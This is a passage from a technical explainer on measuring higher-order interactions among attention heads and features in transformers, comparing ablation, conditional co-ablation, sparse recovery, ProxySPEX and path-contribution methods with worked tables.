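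Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, draws a stronger conclusion from subadditive damage. The study examines features rather than heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. A feature is a direction in the residual stream, found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each state of the stream with a few active directions.

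Kendiukhov chose eight triplets of features with related biological functions, such as cell division or metabolism. Each triplet has features from layers 0, 5 and 11. Kendiukhov set these features to zero in all seven combinations, using 200 cells per combination, and measured the effect on features in layer 17. The joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. Among 5,000 measured effects of triplets on later features, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7.

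Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, and that the model has "no higher-order logical gates that require the simultaneous presence of multiple pathway features". But the second conclusion doesn't follow, because a gate that needs several features at once also produces subadditive damage. With an ideal AND, removing one, two or three features does the same damage, so the ratio of joint damage to the sum of the individual damages is 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets.

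The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 isn't evidence of deeper redundancy either. Suppose each single effect is 1 and the average ratios apply to every pair and triplet:

| Pattern | Ratio for pairs | Ratio for triplets | I for each pair | I(A,B,C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal AND | 0.50 | 0.33 | −1 | +1 |
| Measured pair ratio, no third-order interaction | 0.74 | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0 |
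| Measured ratios | 0.74 | 0.59 | −0.52 | +0.33 |

Pair interactions of −0.52 alone would lower the triplet ratio to 0.48. The measured ratio is higher, which implies a positive third-order interaction of roughly 0.33, estimated from averages. An AND also has negative pair interactions and a positive third-order interaction. Kendiukhov gives the formula for the third-order interaction but reports no values for it. The study's test for synergy checks whether the triplet's effect exceeds the sum of the single effects. An ideal AND fails this test even though its third-order interaction is +1.

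Another of Kendiukhov's measurements fits an AND just as well as redundancy. After removing two features, removing the third adds little, with median values from 0.006 to 0.184 across the triplets. If the features backed one another up, the last removal should do the most damage, because nothing would be left to take over. In an AND, the last removal does nothing because the first has already broken the process. The features also come from three different layers, so an earlier one could act through a later one, which would make the damage subadditive too.

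These results don't prove that Geneformer contains ANDs. The ratios use absolute effect sizes, so two features that push a later feature in opposite directions also give a low ratio, as would effects that level off at a maximum. The results do count against a triplet in which any one feature is enough, because its joint effect would far exceed the sum of the single effects.

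## How can higher-order interactions be found without testing every combination?

The number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17.2 million sets of four. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the heads one at a time on 48 prompts takes 2.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, and that the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B take 180 seconds. At those speeds, larger sets would take:

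| Heads ablated together | GPT-2 small: sets | Time | Llama-3.1-8B: sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3 seconds | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3 minutes | 523,776 | 26 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 | 3 hours | 178 million | 1 year |
| 4 | 17.2 million | 4 days | 45.5 billion | 250 years |

With 1,000 prompts, each of these times would be about 21 times longer. Aghilar and colleagues could test every subset only because they chose ten heads, which have 1,024 subsets, while the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets.

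Methods that don't test every combination need an extra assumption. Some start from heads that researchers already know to be important, and others assume that only a few interactions matter.

### Removing a known set and measuring again

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads that become important once a known set of heads is missing. In the IOI circuit, the known set S is the three name movers, and the other 141 heads are the candidates. The method has six steps:

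1. Run the intact model and record the logits of the whole vocabulary.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together. The resulting logits are the new reference.
4. With S still missing, ablate each candidate again and record the change from the new reference.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.
6. Rank the candidates by this growth.

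A perfect backup has no effect in step 2 and a large effect in step 4, so it ranks high. A head that has the same effect in both steps scores zero, even if that effect is large.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities:

size(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the weighted average change. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that all the logits share, which has no effect on the probabilities.

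The IOI search takes 284 runs per prompt, two for the references and two for each candidate. On 48 prompts, it takes less than six seconds of computing. The same search in Llama-3.1-8B takes about six minutes.

### Why one comparison covers every order

In terms of damage, the change in the effect of a candidate u is

D(S ∪ {u}) − D(S) − D(u)

This is the usual interaction formula with S treated as a single component. By the expansion in the previous section, it equals the sum of all interactions between u and one or more heads in S. If S contains three name movers, the sum includes three pair interactions, three third-order interactions and one fourth-order interaction. Gong and colleagues prove this for the whole vector of logits.

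The comparison gives only the total, so it can't show which order is responsible. Here are four idealised cases in which S contains two heads, A and B:

| Gate | I(u,A) | I(u,B) | I(u,A,B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either u or A is enough, B is irrelevant | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Any one of the three is enough | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Any two of the three are enough | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| All three needed | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

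The first two gates have the same total, although one is a pair interaction and the other is purely third-order. In the third gate, the terms cancel. Removing A and B already eliminates the behaviour, so also removing u has no further effect. The method therefore misses u, even though u interacts with both A and B, but would have detected it if only A had been removed.

S can also be too small. If any one of four heads is enough, removing two of them doesn't make either remaining head important, because the other is still enough. The method finds this kind of gate only when S contains all but one of its heads.

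If S is small, a researcher can then separate the interactions by order. For the three name movers, this means ablating each candidate head together with each of the name movers' eight subsets, which takes 1,136 runs in total. Each head added to S doubles the number of runs.

The ranking also ignores the direction of effects and compares only their sizes. Backup head 11.2 has the largest interaction with the name movers in the logit difference. When they are missing, its effect changes from −0.36 to +0.24. Because the size of the effect falls, a ranking by growth in effect size on the logit difference would put the head near the bottom. Gong and colleagues' score instead covers the whole vocabulary, so it is a weak guide to the choice between the two names. For each of the eight documented backups, less than 1% of the measured effect lies in the direction that separates "Mary" from "John".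 A high rank is therefore a reason to measure I in the logit difference, but it doesn't establish an OR by itself.

### Does it find the backup heads?

Gong and colleagues test the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

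| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head with the name movers missing | 0.758 |
| Growth from the first effect to the third (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction, which removes heads that were important all along. Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight backups are in the top eight, and about six are in the top 20.

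The list of eight backups is also an uncertain standard, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that several of them become hardly more important when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any name movers. They looked for heads in the intact model that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the output. They found five, three of which were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

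Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to produce similar results. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. Starting from these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Adding unrelated heads to the name movers does less harm, lowering the score to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

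These results are weaker evidence that higher-order interactions matter. A version that adds up only the three pair interactions scores 0.927, though it takes about twice as many runs. Starting from a single name mover, which leaves only a pair interaction to measure, scores 0.94. For finding these backups, the main advantage of covering every order is needing fewer runs.

Joint ablations confirm that the two groups back each other up:

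| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the damages nearly add. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, or 55% of the joint damage. This is close to the 56% from *Mechanistic Tomography* and again large enough to label the interaction OR.

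Gong and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked heads compensate for the missing name movers. They ablated the name movers and held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead and 0.27 for eight random heads. Half of the top eight are not on Wang and colleagues' list, so heads outside the list may also compensate.

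### Tests on other circuits and models

The evidence from other circuits is less convincing. Gong and colleagues tried four starting sets in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each with three kinds of prompt. For each candidate head, they measured how much performance fell when they stopped it from responding to the loss of the starting set. The ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

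They also tested eight models from six other families on repeated sequences of random tokens. The method started with each model's four strongest induction heads and selected ten more. In every model, removing all 14 did more damage than removing the original four plus ten random heads. It did 6.7 times as much on average, though one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised that average considerably with a ratio of 22.5. A gradient-based score from the intact model, which needs no starting set, did slightly better, with an average ratio of 6.9. One reason may be that this test measures all damage, so heads that were already important count as much as backups. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method finds backups in these models.

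Gong and colleagues treat choosing the starting set as a separate problem. In the IOI circuit, restoration scores would be a reasonable guide, because restoring name mover 9.9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, even though ablating it does little damage. For an unfamiliar behaviour, researchers may not know any suitable heads.

### Learning from random ablations

Sparse recovery needs no starting set. The experimenter ablates many random combinations of heads and looks for a simple formula that predicts all the scores. If effects only add, ablating heads 2 and 5 gives the sum of their individual effects, and ablating heads 2, 7 and 9 gives another sum. With enough of these equations, the experimenter can solve for each head's effect. If only k of the formula's N possible terms matter, roughly k·log(N/k) runs can be enough, far fewer than N.

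*Mechanistic Tomography* extends this to pairs with what it calls lifted measurements. The formula gets a term for each pair, and that term is active only in runs that change both components. The paper tests the method on an artificial system with 64 components, which gives 64 single terms and 2,016 pair terms. Only four terms are nonzero, two of them pairs. An algorithm that adds one term at a time found both pairs and predicted new combinations well after 64 to 72 measurements, whereas testing each pair would take 2,016. Formulas without pair terms explained less than half the variance in new combinations, even with 256 measurements.

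The test was favourable because the system contained very few pairwise interactions and no higher-order ones. Real heads may have many weak interactions, and including triples would add 41,664 terms.

Random ablations can also leave two explanations indistinguishable. If head 5 is ablated in exactly the same runs as head 8, it is impossible to tell from those runs which one caused the damage. *Mechanistic Tomography* creates this problem deliberately by giving an irrelevant component the same ablation pattern as a relevant one. New runs that ablate only one of the two can reveal that the damage was attributed to the wrong component. Testing on new runs therefore helps identify interactions as well as measure prediction accuracy.

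### Finding interactions of any order

SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX look for interactions without fixing their order in advance. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, report that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. Their own method gets equally good predictions with about a tenth as many. It works as follows:

1. Keep or remove each component at random, with equal probability, and record the score. Repeat this for thousands of combinations.
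2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Every branch depends on whether one component is present, so a path with three branches can represent a three-way interaction.
3. Convert the trees into a sum of separate effects and interactions, and keep only the largest terms. About 200 were enough in two of the study's tests.

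The method assumes that few interactions matter, that most involve few components, and that they are hierarchical, meaning that if an interaction among three components is important, so are the effects of its pairs and single members. Butler and colleagues checked the last assumption on a text task and an image-captioning task, where the components were words and image patches. When they dropped one member from each of the largest interactions, over 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest. They did not report the same check for attention heads.

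Some gates that pairwise ablation misses fit the assumption, because the method averages over random states of the other heads. If any one of three heads is enough, removing one or two from the intact model does nothing. But when half the heads are missing at random, each of the three is essential in the quarter of runs where the other two are gone. Removing it therefore does an average damage of 1/4, and the average interaction of each pair is 1/2. A tree can find the gate by following these single-head and pair effects. It can't find the parity of three heads this way, because all the single-head and pair effects average to zero. In Butler and colleagues' simulations, boosted trees did poorly on functions made only of five-way interactions of this kind.

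### ProxySPEX on attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They searched three layers (96 heads) at a time, near the start, middle and end of the model. The task was to answer 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They used accuracy on 120 of them as the score and kept the other 111 for testing.

Each search used 5,000 random combinations, slightly more than the 4,560 runs needed for all pairs of 96 heads but far fewer than the 142,880 needed for all triples. It took about two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor. Butler and colleagues then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep. At every size they tested, the reduced model answered more test questions correctly than one chosen by an additive formula or the best of 5,000 random choices. Including interactions therefore helped to predict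 which heads could be removed.

Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers, especially interactions within a layer. This could be because a later computation combines the outputs of those heads. But the experiment also creates some of these interactions. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scale up the remaining ones. If 16 of 32 heads remain, their outputs are doubled; if 15 remain, they are multiplied by 2.13. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many others in its layer are present. The scaling is the same in all three groups of layers, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase with depth. Measuring accuracy can also create interactions, because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling.

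The results also describe a model with many of its heads removed. A random combination keeps about 48 of the 96 heads, and almost all combinations keep between 33 and 63, so probably none of the 5,000 is close to the intact model, where researchers measure the pairwise labels. Because a pair's interaction can change when other heads are missing, an interaction that ProxySPEX finds may be weak or absent in normal operation. Testing its strongest interactions by direct ablation from the intact model would show whether they also occur there.

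### Dividing the output among paths

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* divides the output among complete paths, each of which can pass through several heads, without removing any components. To find a path's contribution, the method multiplies the derivatives along its connections, where each derivative measures how strongly one component responds to the one before. It averages this product as the input moves gradually from a neutral baseline to its actual value. The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the change in the output.

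A search algorithm can find the strongest paths without listing them all. It builds paths one step at a time, calculates an upper limit on the contribution each partial path could make, and extends the path with the highest limit first. Once a complete path's contribution exceeds the upper limit for every unfinished path, it must be the strongest remaining. The algorithm worked on a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested.

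Path analysis can reveal effects that cancel. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, one active neuron contributed almost nothing to the output for "3" on images of that digit, because its strong positive and negative paths were nearly equal in size. An attention head could look unimportant for the same reason.

Path contributions don't replace the labels, however. Suppose heads A and B each move from 0 to 1, and the final score is 1 in three different models:

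| Model | Score | Total contribution of each head | Damage from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 1/2 | 0 |
| Additive | a/2 + b/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the OR model, if a separate unit computes ab, each head has a direct path that contributes +1 and a path through that unit that contributes −1/2. Only these separate contributions, not their totals, distinguish the OR model from the other two. The AND and additive models match each other even path by path, so to distinguish them the experimenter would have to ablate the heads or examine how the contribution changes on the way from the baseline. The paper tests attention heads only in the image classifier ViT-B/16, not in a language model, and the balance of positive and negative effects in ViT-B/16 varies between images.

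### When adding up single effects is enough

Researchers can ignore interactions for some purposes. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for the few heads that a model needs for a particular skill, such as arithmetic or writing code. They zero random sets of heads and measure the model's accuracy. They then treat interactions as noise and fit a formula with one term per head, using a penalty that sets most terms to zero.

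This takes 100 to 200 runs for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B. Two slower methods provide a comparison. One ablates each head separately and takes the five most damaging. The other, a greedy search, removes the most damaging head and then tests all the others again before choosing the next. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses without the five heads that each method selects:

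| Skill | Greedy search (5,120 runs) | Single ablations (1,024 runs) | Additive formula (100–200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The additive formula does about as well as single ablations on mathematics and code, with far fewer runs. The greedy search does best on all four skills, and beats single ablations by a wide margin on swearing and rhyming. Since it repeats the tests after each removal, it can find heads that become important only when others are missing. Its better results suggest that interactions affect which five heads do the most damage when removed, though differences between small test samples may account for some of the gap.

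An additive formula fitted to random ablations can also detect some backups. Each head's term reflects its average effect while various other heads are missing, so a backup's term includes some of the effect it has when the heads it backs up are missing. That might explain why the formula does almost as well as the greedy search on swearing, where single ablations do much worse.

Bair and colleagues conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. On mathematics problems, their method produced a 41.1-point drop in accuracy with 300 runs, and ProxySPEX produced a 41.9-point drop with 500. ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads, while their method searched all 1,024. However, they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues used, and the comparison tests whether a method finds important heads, not whether it finds interactions.

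Finding important heads doesn't show how they work together. Two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for 35 points of the loss in mathematics. According to earlier research that Bair and colleagues cite, one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A model that needs both numbers might well use the two heads as an AND, but an additive formula can't show whether it does.

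### Deciding when to stop

*Mechanistic Tomography* recommends, as a general rule, adding interaction terms only if they improve predictions for ablations not used to fit the formula. A formula with more terms always fits the original ablations at least as well, so only new ablations can show whether the extra terms describe the model or just the noise.

The paper's two experiments on pretrained models lead to opposite decisions. In the IOI circuit, the interactions between groups of heads reduce the prediction error, as described earlier, so the paper adds them. The variance explained follows the same pattern:

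| Terms in the formula | Variance explained in unseen ablations |
|---|---|
| Separate effects for the three groups | 75.2% |
| Plus name movers × backups | 77.4% |
| Plus name movers × negative name movers | 88.7% |
| Plus backups × negative name movers | 75.4% |
| Plus all three interactions | 90.7% |

Giving each of the 13 heads its own effect, without interactions, raises the first figure only to 75.9%, so the additive formula fails mainly because it lacks interactions.

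In the experiment on refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the additive formula already explains 98.3% of the variance. Adding the pair terms makes the average error 0.3% larger, with a 95% interval from 3.6% larger to 5.7% smaller. The paper had set 5% as the smallest worthwhile improvement, so it keeps the additive formula, but it notes that the interval doesn't quite rule out a useful gain. The experiment changes directions in the residual stream rather than heads, so the result doesn't show that Qwen's attention heads act independently.

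For attention heads, the rule could work like this:

1. Choose the score, the replacement values and the kinds of ablation that the formula should predict.
2. Set aside some combinations of heads, and some prompts, for the final test.
3. Fit an additive formula to the remaining runs.
4. Add pair terms, and keep them if they reduce the error on unseen combinations by more than a margin fixed in advance.
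5. Repeat with third-order terms, and stop when the improvement falls below the margin.

If the error stays well above what sampling noise would produce and adding terms doesn't reduce it, the heads may be the wrong components for describing the computation.

The decision applies only to the kinds of ablation in the test. The interaction between the backups and the negative name movers is 0.50 when both groups are completely absent, but its term barely improves the predictions in the table because most of those ablations remove only part of each group. A test can also miss a gate entirely if the combination that reveals it is rare. Suppose any one of three heads is enough, and each run removes 5% of the heads at random. All three are then missing in only one run in 8,000, so an additive formula could pass a test of several hundred runs without the gate ever affecting a score. Removing half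 the heads would leave all three missing in one run in eight, but would also disrupt much of the rest of the model. *Mechanistic Tomography* therefore includes more runs in which at least two name movers are missing. A researcher who suspects a particular group of backups should likewise include the joint ablation of that group in the test set.
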